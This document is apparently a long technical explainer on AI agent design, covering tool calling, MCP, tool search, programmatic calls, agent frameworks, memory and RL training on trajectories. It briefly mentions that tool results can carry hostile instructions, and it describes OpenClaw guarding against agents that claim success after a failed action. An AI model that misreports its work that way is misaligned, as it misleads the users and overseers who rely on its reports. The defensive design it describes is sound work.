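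Anthropic offers this kind of guarantee as "strict mode", which builds its grammar from all the tools the developer has declared. The grammar controls only the form of a call, so it can require a city but can't ensure that Bergen is the city the user meant. It can also hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. If the user wants the weather for a day next month and the model starts a call anyway, the grammar makes it pick one of the seven allowed days, and the tool returns a forecast for the wrong date.

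Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models and found three common problems: calls to tools that didn't exist, missing parameters and incorrect parameters. A strict grammar can prevent calls to nonexistent tools, and it can prevent missing parameters if the schema marks them as required. It can prevent incorrect parameters only when the wrong value has the wrong form. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these errors may be less frequent today.

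Some mistakes come from conventions that a schema doesn't express. A due-date field might accept any text, while the service behind it can parse "2024-11-06" but not "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's solution, described in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, is to add one to five sample calls to a tool's declaration. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%. This brings back few-shot examples in a smaller form. ReAct's examples showed how to solve a whole task, whereas these only show how to fill in one tool's fields, so they don't have to resemble the user's task.

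### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling standardised how models call tools, but developers still had to write the code that ran each tool. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate pieces of software. If they all use the same protocol, each application and each service needs only one piece, or 110 in total. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as such a protocol in November 2024.

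An MCP server is a program that offers a service's tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's scaffold that communicates with it. A weather company could run a server, and any agent with a client could then use it. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the lookup works like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server replies with the name, description and input schema of each tool, including `get_weather`.
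3. The scaffold gives these declarations to the model, as it would with any other functions.
4. The model writes a call to `get_weather`.
5. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request.
6. The server runs the tool and returns the forecast, which the scaffold adds to the model's context as an observation.

The main part of the request in step 5 looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
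  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "day": "Saturday"}
  }
}
```

With MCP, the model calls tools the same way it does in ordinary function calling. MCP only standardises where the tool declarations come from and where the calls go.

Until July 2026, the client and server had to open a session before exchanging these messages. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, every request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. This makes a busy service easier to run on many machines. To keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, a server can return an identifier for the model to include in its next call. The maintainers found this more effective than keeping the information in a hidden session, because the model can see the identifier and pass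 it from one tool to another.

A server can also request more input from the user partway through a tool call. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm a query that would delete data.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. AAIF's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but MCP's maintainers still control the protocol's technical direction. Linux Foundation (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the top tier of members. Another 97 organisations had joined by February 2026, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs AAIF's board and works for Amazon Web Services.

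Competing companies have adopted the protocol in their products too. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the programs that support it, and counts 10,000 active servers. Claude's directory includes just over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to nearly half a billion in July 2026. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so these figures suggest heavy use but don't measure the number of users.

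### How much room the declarations take

Easy connections bring back the problem that ToolLLM faced in 2023, because every tool's declaration takes up part of the context window. In its article on advanced tool use, Anthropic gives an example with five MCP servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 |
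| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 |

That is about 950 tokens per tool, although Slack's tools average twice as many. In its documentation for building agents, Anthropic gives a lower estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each. The table below applies the lowest and highest of these rates to larger collections.

| Tools | At 200 tokens each | At 950 tokens each |
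|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 95,000 |
| 300 | 60,000 | 285,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 950,000 |
| 16,464 (all of ToolBench) | 3.3 million | 15.6 million |

A few hundred tools would therefore fit in the million-token context windows of some current models. Prompt caching also makes them fairly cheap to resend. Writing 285,000 tokens to the cache on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $2.85 at the prices given earlier, and reading them back would cost about 6 cents at each later step.

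Caching doesn't help the model choose, though. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are a common cause of mistakes. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers described the same two problems with servers that offer a hundred tools. They are starting work on a way for a server to show a small part of its catalogue first and reveal more as the conversation continues.

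### Letting the model search for tools

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers defer a tool, which means leaving its declaration out of the model's context until the model looks for it. With Anthropic's version, the weather request would go as follows:

1. The developer declares all the tools but marks most of them as deferred. The model starts with only a search tool and a few tools it uses often.
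2. The model writes a search, such as `weather|forecast`, which matches either word.
3. The search tool compares this with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and their arguments, then returns the three to five best matches.
4. The full declarations of those tools go into the conversation at that point.
5. The model calls `get_weather` in the usual way.

The new declarations come after everything the model has already processed, so the start of the prompt stays the same and the cache remains valid.

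In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool collections, it also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a test of tool search on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. This saving looks smaller than Anthropic's partly because it covers the whole task, including the work after the search, while Anthropic's figure covers only the starting context. Together, the results suggest that tool search reliably saves tokens, but its effect on accuracy depends on how well the model handles a long list of tools.

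The two designs also differ in what the model is given at the start. Anthropic's gives it nothing about a deferred tool. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends sorting functions into groups, ideally of fewer than ten, and the model starts with each group's name and description. These take up some room, but they make the model less likely to overlook a whole category of tools. OpenAI also lets the developer's own program do the search, which is useful if, for instance, different customers have access to different tools.

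Searching for tools adds a step before the first call, so it isn't always worthwhile. Anthropic advises against it for collections of fewer than ten tools and for agents that use all their tools in every session. Anthropic's search tool also doesn't work with tool declarations that contain sample calls, so developers have to choose between the two.

### What changed since ToolLLM's retriever

Tool search keeps the basic idea of ToolLLM's retriever, which also compared a query with the tools' documentation and gave the model about five results. The main difference is that a model with a search tool writes its own query and can search again whenever it needs another tool. ToolLLM's retriever searched only once, before the model started work, using the user's request as the query.

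This matters when the need for a tool becomes clear only during the task. In the earlier Bergen example, the `forecast` API accepted only numeric city codes. ToolLLM's retriever would have had to select `find_city` based on a request that didn't mention codes. A model that can search for tools could try `forecast`, read the error and then look for a tool that supplies city codes.

The model can also choose better search words than the user's. "Will I need an umbrella in Bergen?" shares no useful words with the description of `get_weather`. Word matching did badly in ToolLLM's tests for this reason, and Qin and colleagues had to train an embedding model to learn such connections. A current language model can work out that the question is about weather and search for that, so Anthropic's built-in search only needs to match patterns or words. ReAct also had the model choose the search words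 for its deliberately weak Wikipedia search.

The training has also moved from the search component to the model. OpenAI has trained its recent models to search for tools, mainly within groups of functions and MCP servers, and recommends that developers organize their tools in those forms.

But the model can write bad searches. If a tool's description mentions only "precipitation", a search for "weather" won't find it, and the model may reply that it has no suitable tool. It may also answer from memory without searching. Anthropic therefore advises developers to tell the model which kinds of tools are available and to describe each one in words that a search is likely to contain. A tool named `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query" is hard to find. Renaming it `search_customer_orders` and listing what it can search by makes it much easier to find.

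Developers can replace the built-in search with one that compares embeddings, as ToolLLM's retriever did. Anthropic and OpenAI compared tool search with loading every tool declaration, so their figures don't show whether tool search would beat a trained retriever.

### Programs that call tools

Even when an agent has the right tools, calling them one at a time is slow if a task needs many calls. Suppose the user asks which of 20 Norwegian towns will have the least rain on Saturday. An agent that makes one call per step needs 20 runs of the model to collect the forecasts, then another to compare them. Current models can request several calls in one reply, which avoids most of those runs, but all 20 forecasts still go into the context.

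The alternative is for the model to write a program:

```python
rain = {}
for town in towns:
    report = get_weather(town, "Saturday")
    rain[town] = report["rain_mm"]
print(min(rain, key=rain.get))
```

The model receives only the name of one town. The program also does the comparison, which a model might get wrong if it had to pick out 20 numbers from 20 reports.

In CodeAct, a research method from 2024, the model usually acts by writing Python code. The scaffold runs the code, and the output or error message becomes the next observation. This is still ReAct's loop, but a single action can contain many tool calls and the logic that connects them.

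Anthropic later added a version called programmatic tool calling. The developer chooses which tools the model's code can use, and Anthropic's software turns each into a Python function. The code runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls one of these functions. The developer's own system then runs the tool and sends the result back to the code. When the code finishes, only its output enters the model's context.

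Anthropic gives the example of asking which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model would receive 50 to 100 expense items for each person and have to add them up itself. A program can add up the expenses and return only the two or three people who overspent.

In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, the method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. These gains are modest, and Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks they are based on, so the reduction in tokens is the stronger argument for the method.

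### When single calls work better

When a model writes a program to call tools, it has to choose the steps before it sees any of the results. That is fine when the steps are predictable, as they are for the 20 towns. It is less suitable for questions like ReAct's about the Colorado orogeny, where each search depended on what the last one had found. The model can include conditions for situations it expects, but it can't interpret a surprising result unless the program stops and returns that result to it.

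The model also needs a description of what each tool returns. If the weather service calls its field "precipitation_mm", the program above crashes because it looks for "rain_mm", while a model reading the report directly would understand either name. A declaration therefore needs to cover more than a tool's inputs, and Anthropic advises developers to document the output format too.

Single calls are simpler for quick lookups with short answers, and better when the model should read everything the tools return. A program can count how many customer complaints contain the word "refund", but the model would probably have to read them to tell which customers had been treated unfairly. Reading everything is also risky, because a tool's result can contain hostile instructions.

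Programs need care when their calls have lasting effects. If a program sends 20 emails and crashes after the twelfth, running it again from the beginning sends 12 people the same message twice. Anthropic recommends programmatic calling for operations that are safe to repeat. With single calls, the scaffold returns the result of each email before the model sends the next, so the model can stop as soon as a result shows a problem.

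## What do present agent frameworks keep from the three designs?

Most agent frameworks still run ReAct's loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. They also have memory and helper agents like Auto-GPT's and a tool retriever like ToolLLM's, but they rarely search a tree of calls as ToolLLM did. Only some frameworks cite ReAct as a source, and others may have arrived at the loop independently, because it is a fairly obvious thing to build around a model that can call tools.

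### Frameworks that name ReAct

LangChain has the clearest link to the three designs, since its first agents followed ReAct. LangGraph, its later toolkit, represents an agent as a graph, with one node that runs the model and another that runs the tools. For some time, its ready-made agent was a function named `create_react_agent`, which kept ReAct's loop but used structured tool calls instead of lines of text. The agent's state is a list of messages, which LangGraph can save after each step so that an interrupted run can continue. A run ends when it reaches a step limit or when the model replies without calling a tool. In 2025, LangChain replaced the function with `create_agent`, which runs the same loop.

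Microsoft's AutoGen (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) also builds directly on ReAct. Its agents work by sending each other messages. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant writes code or a function call, and a "user proxy" runs it and replies with the result. AutoGen calls both of these agents, although the user proxy can work without a model and mostly acts as a scaffold. Each agent's state is the messages it has sent and received. The assistant's default prompt tells it to reply "TERMINATE" when it has finished, and the developer can also cap the number of automatic replies.

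For the household game ALFWorld, the researchers gave this pair ReAct's style of prompting, and the pair did about as well as ReAct. Both systems sometimes got stuck repeating an error. The researchers then added a third agent that supplied common-sense knowledge at the first signs of repetition, such as that you must find and take an object before you can examine it. This improved performance by 15% on average. Wu and colleagues also contrast their design with AutoGPT, because it worked as a single agent.

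### Frameworks that resemble it

OpenAI's Agents SDK, released in March 2025, runs the model, carries out its tool calls and repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a turn limit. The developer can pass the conversation history from one run to the next or have the SDK store it. A model can also hand the conversation to another agent, such as one that specialises in refunds. The loop is the same as ReAct's, but any program that uses function calling needs one like it.

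In CrewAI, from December 2023, the developer defines agents with different roles, assigns them tasks and coordinates them as a team or a workflow. In its simplest mode, the result of each task goes to the next task, and the run ends after the last one. Auto-GPT also had helper agents, but the model decided when to create one.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant, and its Agent SDK lets other developers use the same loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a request to fix the failing tests in a file:

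1. The model runs the tests, and three fail.
2. It reads the file and its tests.
3. It edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass.
4. It replies with a short report and no tool call, which ends the loop.

Developers can limit spending or the number of turns that use tools, but neither limit is on by default. A limit of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a text file on the user's computer, so the user can resume a session later.

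Neither this document nor Anthropic's general guide to Claude Code mentions ReAct, but a University of Virginia course page lists "ReAct-style loops" among the things students should know before a lesson on Claude Code. A 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes the harness, their word for the scaffold, as looping through reasoning, acting and observing. ReAct's cycle has become part of the general description of an agent, so it is harder to tell who took it from whom.

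OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. People mostly talk to it through messaging apps. According to the blog post *How OpenClaw Works #3*, it used a recent existing library, pi-agent-core, for the cycle between model and tools, and added its own retries and summaries. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains that the program keeps each session's transcript in a database and lets only one run write to it at a time. A run normally ends with a final reply to the user, and the program stops any attempt by the model that exceeds a time limit.

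OpenClaw is closer to Auto-GPT than to ReAct in that it can start work without a new message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes scheduled turns in which the model checks whether anything needs the user's attention. Each heartbeat is a separate turn, whereas Auto-GPT ran one long loop toward a goal.

OpenClaw also guards against agents carrying on as if a failed action had worked, a problem Auto-GPT's developers complained about. If a run ends without an answer, OpenClaw can run the model once more without tools. If a tool failed earlier and the model never retried it successfully, OpenClaw tells the model to report the failure instead of claiming success.

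### The components then and now

The last column of the table mainly describes Claude Code and OpenClaw, and other frameworks differ in the details.

| Component | Early form | Usual form in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | ReAct: one action, then one observation | The same cycle, often with several tool calls at once |
| Thoughts | ReAct: sentences in the style of the examples | Reasoning learned in training, with adjustable effort |
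| Plan | Auto-GPT: rewritten in every reply | Part of the model's reasoning, a task list or a plan the user approves |
| Memory | Auto-GPT: similarity search over past cycles | Text files, plus a summary of older messages |
| Delegation | Auto-GPT: GPT-3.5 helpers without commands | Subagents with tools and their own context windows |
| Tool choice | ToolLLM: a retriever picks five APIs at the start | The model searches for tools as it works |
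| Backtracking | ToolLLM: the scaffold returns to an earlier state | The model tries something else, or the user restores a saved state |
| Stopping | ReAct: a finish action or a step limit | A reply without a tool call, with optional limits on turns or cost |

Stopping when a reply contains no tool call is simpler than using ReAct's finish action, but it can end the task too early. If the model writes "Now I'll run the tests" without calling the tool, a basic loop treats this as the final answer. Some OpenAI models can signal that their turn is unfinished, and OpenClaw then runs the model again even if the reply contained only text.

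Some of the repair code that Auto-GPT needed remains even with function calling. OpenClaw can convert the text "2" into the number 2 when a tool expects a number. If the model writes a tool call as ordinary text, as ReAct's models always did, OpenClaw can prompt it once to make the call properly.

### Files and summaries instead of a vector store

Present agents usually summarise old messages, which developers call compaction, whereas Auto-GPT retrieved them by similarity. When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the most recent exchanges.

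A summary covers more old records than Auto-GPT's similarity search, which returns a few in full, but it keeps only a little about each. For example, a summary can list every page that BridgeGPT, the earlier example agent, failed to open, while the search might miss those records. But a summary can leave out something important, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost.

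Instructions that must last therefore go in a file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two such files. The user writes `CLAUDE.md`, which contains the project's rules, and the scaffold includes it in every request, much as Auto-GPT repeated the goals in every prompt. The model writes `MEMORY.md`, where it saves information such as the user's preferences. Each new session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever is shorter.

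OpenClaw works in a similar way. According to its *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". One file contains the user's preferences, another contains lasting facts and decisions, and dated files contain daily notes. Before OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, it runs a turn hidden from the user that reminds the model to save anything important, whereas Auto-GPT let the model decide when to save.

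Embeddings are still useful for finding notes. OpenClaw combines an embedding search with a keyword search that works better for exact names and codes. The text files are now the memory and the embeddings are only an index to them, so a user can delete the index and rebuild it from the files, or correct a mistake by editing a file. The model can also write its own search queries, whereas Auto-GPT always searched with the last nine messages.

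Files can still preserve a wrong guess, as Auto-GPT's memory could, and carry it into the next session. OpenClaw records where its notes came from and leaves files from untrusted sources out of the memory it loads automatically. This helps more with text from a hostile website than with the model's own errors.

### From rewritten plans to task lists, and partly back

Auto-GPT rewrote its plan in every reply, while BabyAGI stored a list of tasks. Claude Code later gave the model tools for keeping such a list and marking each task as pending, in progress or completed. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Todo tracking* described how the company's SDK automatically created these lists for tasks with three or more distinct actions.

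According to the current version of Anthropic's *Todo tracking*, Anthropic has since turned these tools off by default for its newer models, which can keep track of long tasks without a written list. It now recommends them only for applications that read the list, such as to show the user's progress. Anthropic doesn't publish success rates with and without the list, so it isn't clear how much the change matters. A list could still help if a summary omits part of the plan.

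Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the model can read files and propose changes but can't edit the source code without permission. The user can correct the plan before the work starts. Auto-GPT showed its plan too, but by default it asked for approval of each command.

### Subagents with their own context

A subagent in Claude Code is a full agent with tools, unlike Auto-GPT's text-only helpers. It usually starts with an empty conversation, runs its own loop and returns only its final answer, which the main agent receives as the result of a tool call.

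The main benefit of a subagent is that it saves space in the main agent's context. Suppose a subagent reads 20 web pages of 3,000 tokens each and returns a 500-token answer. If the main agent had read the pages itself, its context would hold 60,000 tokens of web pages, and the scaffold would send the model 600,000 tokens of them over the next ten steps. With the subagent, it sends only the answer, which adds up to 5,000 tokens over the same ten steps. Prompt caching would make the repeated pages cheaper, but they would still take up space in the context window.

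However, the main agent doesn't receive the steps behind the subagent's answer, so it may be unable to detect that the subagent misread a page or left out a relevant fact. Subagents also cost money, so the spending limit in Anthropic's SDK covers them.

The subagents described above report only to the agent that started them. Anthropic also has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which several Claude Code sessions share a task list and message each other. Agent teams are closer to AutoGen's group chats, in which a manager chooses who speaks next and sends each message to everyone.

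A separate agent can also act as a critic, in place of Auto-GPT's self-criticism. Wu and colleagues compared one agent that wrote code and checked its safety with a design in which a second agent did the checking. On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the second agent improved the score for identifying unsafe code by 35% with GPT-3.5 and by 8% with GPT-4.

### Going back to an earlier state

Ordinary agent loops today have no search like ToolLLM's, so a failed call stays in the transcript. The model can reconsider any earlier decision, including its first, but nothing makes it go back further than its last mistake.

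Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before the model edits it. The user can restore an earlier state, or fork a session, which copies the conversation so that two approaches can continue separately. This is the same branching as in ToolLLM's tree, except that a person usually chooses the branch. Restoring an earlier state brings back the files as well as the conversation, whereas ToolLLM restored only the transcript. It can't undo changes to a remote database or service, so the user has to control those through permissions.

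### Fixing the calls in advance

Most frameworks kept ReAct's practice of choosing each action after seeing the last result, but some designs reject it. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", has the model plan all its tool calls at the start. A planner writes the calls, a worker runs them, and a solver writes the answer from the plan and the results.

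A later call can use an earlier result through a placeholder. For ReAct's question about what else can control the program the Apple Remote was designed for, a plan might look like this:

```
Plan: Find the program the remote was designed for.
#E1 = Wikipedia[Apple Remote]
#E2 = LLM[Name the program, using #E1]
Plan: Find out what else controls that program.
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
```

The worker replaces each placeholder with the real result, so the last line becomes a search for "Front Row". As in ReAct's run, that search returns only a list of similar titles. This plan has no step for choosing one and searching again, so the solver would have to answer from the list or from memory.

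The advantage is cost. If the prompt has p tokens and each of n steps adds k tokens, the planner and solver together read at most about

2p + nk

tokens. With the earlier example of a 2,000-token prompt, 300 tokens per step and seven steps, that is 6,100 tokens, compared with 20,300 for ReAct. Xu and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-3.5 on six public benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per question. The last column is the better of two prompts without tools, one with chain of thought and one without.

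| Benchmark | ReAct | ReWOO | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens | Best without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 | 41.6 |
| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 | 67.4 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 | 64.6 |
| PhysicsQA | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 | 62.2 |
| Sports questions | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 | 68.0 |

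ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average. The paper also reports an absolute accuracy gain of 4.4%, but the differences in its table average 2.6 percentage points, so 4.4% is probably the relative gain. On PhysicsQA, which has 53 questions, ReWOO got only one more right than ReAct. On HotpotQA, ReAct was slightly ahead when an answer had to match the reference exactly. Planning ahead saved a lot of tokens without losing accuracy on questions that needed only a few steps. On three of the six benchmarks, GPT-3.5 did better with no tools.

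Planning ahead also made it easier to train a small planner, because the training examples didn't have to include tool results. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write about 4,000 plans, kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those. This model could match GPT-3.5 when neither had worked examples in its prompt.

Prompt caching has since removed much of ReWOO's cost advantage on short tasks. At the standard caching rates given earlier, the seven-step ReAct run costs as much as 6,400 uncached tokens, close to ReWOO's 6,100. The gap is larger at 50 steps, but few tasks that long are predictable enough to plan completely at the start.

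More flexible plan-then-execute designs let the model revise its plan after some steps, which brings back part of ReAct's loop and the extra model calls it requires. In programmatic tool calling, a more recent way to plan calls in advance, the model writes a program that makes the calls. Unlike ReWOO's plan, the program can contain loops and conditions, and the model can write another one after reading the output. The approach resembles ReWOO, but Anthropic doesn't present it as derived from ReWOO.

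### Workflows and agents

In ReWOO, the model writes the plan and ordinary code follows it. In a workflow, a developer writes both the plan and the code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang first published in December 2024, defines workflows as systems that follow "predefined code paths" and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Willison, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*, welcomed the clear definition, because most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares theirs.

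A simple workflow runs the model several times in a fixed order. For example, the model might write an outline, check that it meets set criteria and then write the document. Another kind sorts incoming requests, such as by sending refund requests to one prompt and technical questions to another. A third has one run of the model write a translation and another criticise it, repeating this until the result is good enough. In all three, the developer has decided in advance which steps can come next.

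Workflows are more predictable than agents. Suppose a shop automates refunds with three steps: look up the order, check it against the refund policy and pay the customer. Every request goes through the policy check, and the developer can test each step separately. If two of the steps use a model, each refund needs exactly two model runs, so the cost is easy to estimate. An agent might take three turns or thirty, and it might skip the policy check.

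An agent is useful because real requests don't always fit a workflow's steps. A customer may give the wrong order number, or want to return one item from an order and exchange another. The workflow fails unless the developer has written a branch for that case, while an agent can read the error, search by email address or ask the customer. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, also lists recovery from errors as a strength of agents. An agent's freedom to choose its steps also lets mistakes build up, so Schluntz and Zhang recommend extensive testing in a sandbox.

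Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest design that might work. For many applications, they think a single run of the model with retrieved information and a few examples is enough. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Programming is a good fit because the agent can check its changes with automated tests. They also warn that frameworks can hide the prompts and replies, which makes mistakes harder to find, and suggest calling the model directly at first.

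Many systems combine the two. The AutoGPT Platform, for instance, lets users put a model-driven loop inside a fixed workflow. A developer can also put fixed rules inside an agent. Anthropic's SDK can run the developer's code before every tool call and block any call that fails a check. The refund agent could then handle the conversation without a fixed script, but any payment that broke the shop's policy would fail, and the model would receive the rejection as its next observation.

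## Did agents improve through better scaffolds or better models?

ReAct's loop has hardly changed since 2022, but the agents that run it now finish far longer tasks. Most of the improvement seems to come from models trained to use tools. Scaffolds still affect the results, and especially the cost. Training also depends on scaffolds, because a model can only practise using tools inside one.

### ReAct as training data

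Yao and colleagues tried this kind of training in the original ReAct paper. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct performed worst of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA. These smaller models had difficulty learning both to reason and to act from six examples.

Writing thousands of trajectories by hand was impractical, so the researchers had ReAct produce them and kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer. At PaLM-540B's success rate of 27.4%, collecting that many would take about 11,000 attempts. They then fine-tuned the two smaller models to write the whole trajectory from the question alone, and did the same for the other three methods.

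After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, ReAct was the best of the four methods. Fine-tuned with ReAct, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. On this benchmark, fine-tuning more than made up for a model being about eight times smaller.

The other methods gained less because their examples teach particular facts, such as which president Milhouse was named after, and the test asks about different ones. The model also practises stating an answer whether or not it knows one, and some of the reasoning it copies contains invented facts. A model trained on trajectories practises steps that most questions need, such as choosing a name to search for or trying a similar title when the first search fails. Those steps work just as well for facts the model has never seen.

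The length of training fits this explanation. Models that learned to search generally benefited from more training, and the researchers trained them for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 85 passes through the data. Models that learned answers or chains of thought soon got worse, so the researchers trained them for only 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Acting-only models also did much better than those two groups, which suggests that learning to search accounted for most of the gain and the thoughts added less.

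However, a trajectory can reach a correct answer and still contain made-up material. If the 6% rate found in the hand-labelled sample also held for the 3,000 training examples, about 180 of them would have taught the model to make things up.

### More trajectories and more tools

Yao and colleagues thought that more human-written examples might be the best way to improve ReAct. Later researchers mostly had stronger models write the examples. In *FireAct* (2023), Chen, Shu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 500 trajectories from GPT-4, and its HotpotQA score rose by 77% in relative terms. ToolLLaMA's training applied the same idea to thousands of APIs.

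The *Kimi K2* report (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a larger pipeline. The company collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Models also wrote the tasks, each with a list of criteria for success. Simulated users then talked to the agent, while a simulator stood in for the tools, tracked what had changed and sometimes returned errors. A judge model kept only the trajectories that met the criteria. For programming, the company also used real sandboxes, where it ran the code against tests.

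Simulated tools avoid the dead links and changed parameters that caused problems for ToolLLM, and they let an agent practise cancelling a booking without affecting a real hotel. But a simulator can behave differently from the real service, and the model then learns incorrect information about how that service works.

Fine-tuning on any of these collections is still imitation. The model learns to make the calls another model made, but gets little direct information about which of its own habits cause it to fail. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. Yao and colleagues suggested combining ReAct with reinforcement learning in 2022.

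### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model is being trained on ReAct's question about what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. The reference answer is "keyboard function keys", so the model's answer can be checked automatically. In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model attempts the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, which measures how well it did compared with the others. The four attempts here are made up.

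| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the page on Front Row and gives the correct answer | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Answers "Siri Remote" without searching | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Repeats the same search until it runs out of steps | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Finds the right page but answers "Apple TV" | 0 | −0.25 |

The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempt 1 more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four attempts had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

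The method doesn't identify which step in an attempt was responsible for the result. Attempt 4 included a useful search, but the search's tokens also become less likely. The same search appears in attempt 1 with a larger positive advantage, so it still becomes more likely overall. Over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts.

The transcript also contains tokens the model didn't write, such as the text of the Wikipedia page. The training has to leave these out of the loss, the quantity it tries to reduce. The reason comes from the probability of a whole trajectory τ, which has two parts:

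P(τ) = [product of π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens the model wrote] × [probability of each observation, given the action before it]

The model's parameters determine only the first part. Wikipedia returns the same page however the training changes the model, so the second part has no effect on which way the parameters should move. In its simplest form, the loss for attempts i = 1 to 4 is

L = −Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ log π(xᵢₜ | xᵢ₁, …, xᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

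Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token a tool returned. The returned text stays in the context, so the model still learns to respond to it. Practical versions also limit how much the model can change in one step.

Without the mask, training on attempt 1 would reward the model for writing the Wikipedia page itself, which ReAct's scaffold has to prevent by stopping the model at the word "Observation". A page is also usually much longer than the search that requested it, so its tokens could dominate the update. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to use a search engine, and found that accuracy was higher with the mask than without it. Yao and colleagues didn't use a mask in 2022, since they fine-tuned their models to write the observations as well as the thoughts and actions.

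### The same model in different scaffolds

Training can improve a model while its scaffold stays the same. To measure how much the scaffold contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the program around it.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing real software problems. They replaced the ordinary command line with commands designed for a language model, including a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench problems with these commands and 11.0% with only the command line.

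In 2025, the same group released mini-SWE-agent, a minimal successor whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It replaced the special commands with the plain command line. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved about 22% of problems with this scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 about 65% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. Changing the model therefore raised the score by about 50 points. The benchmark's problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

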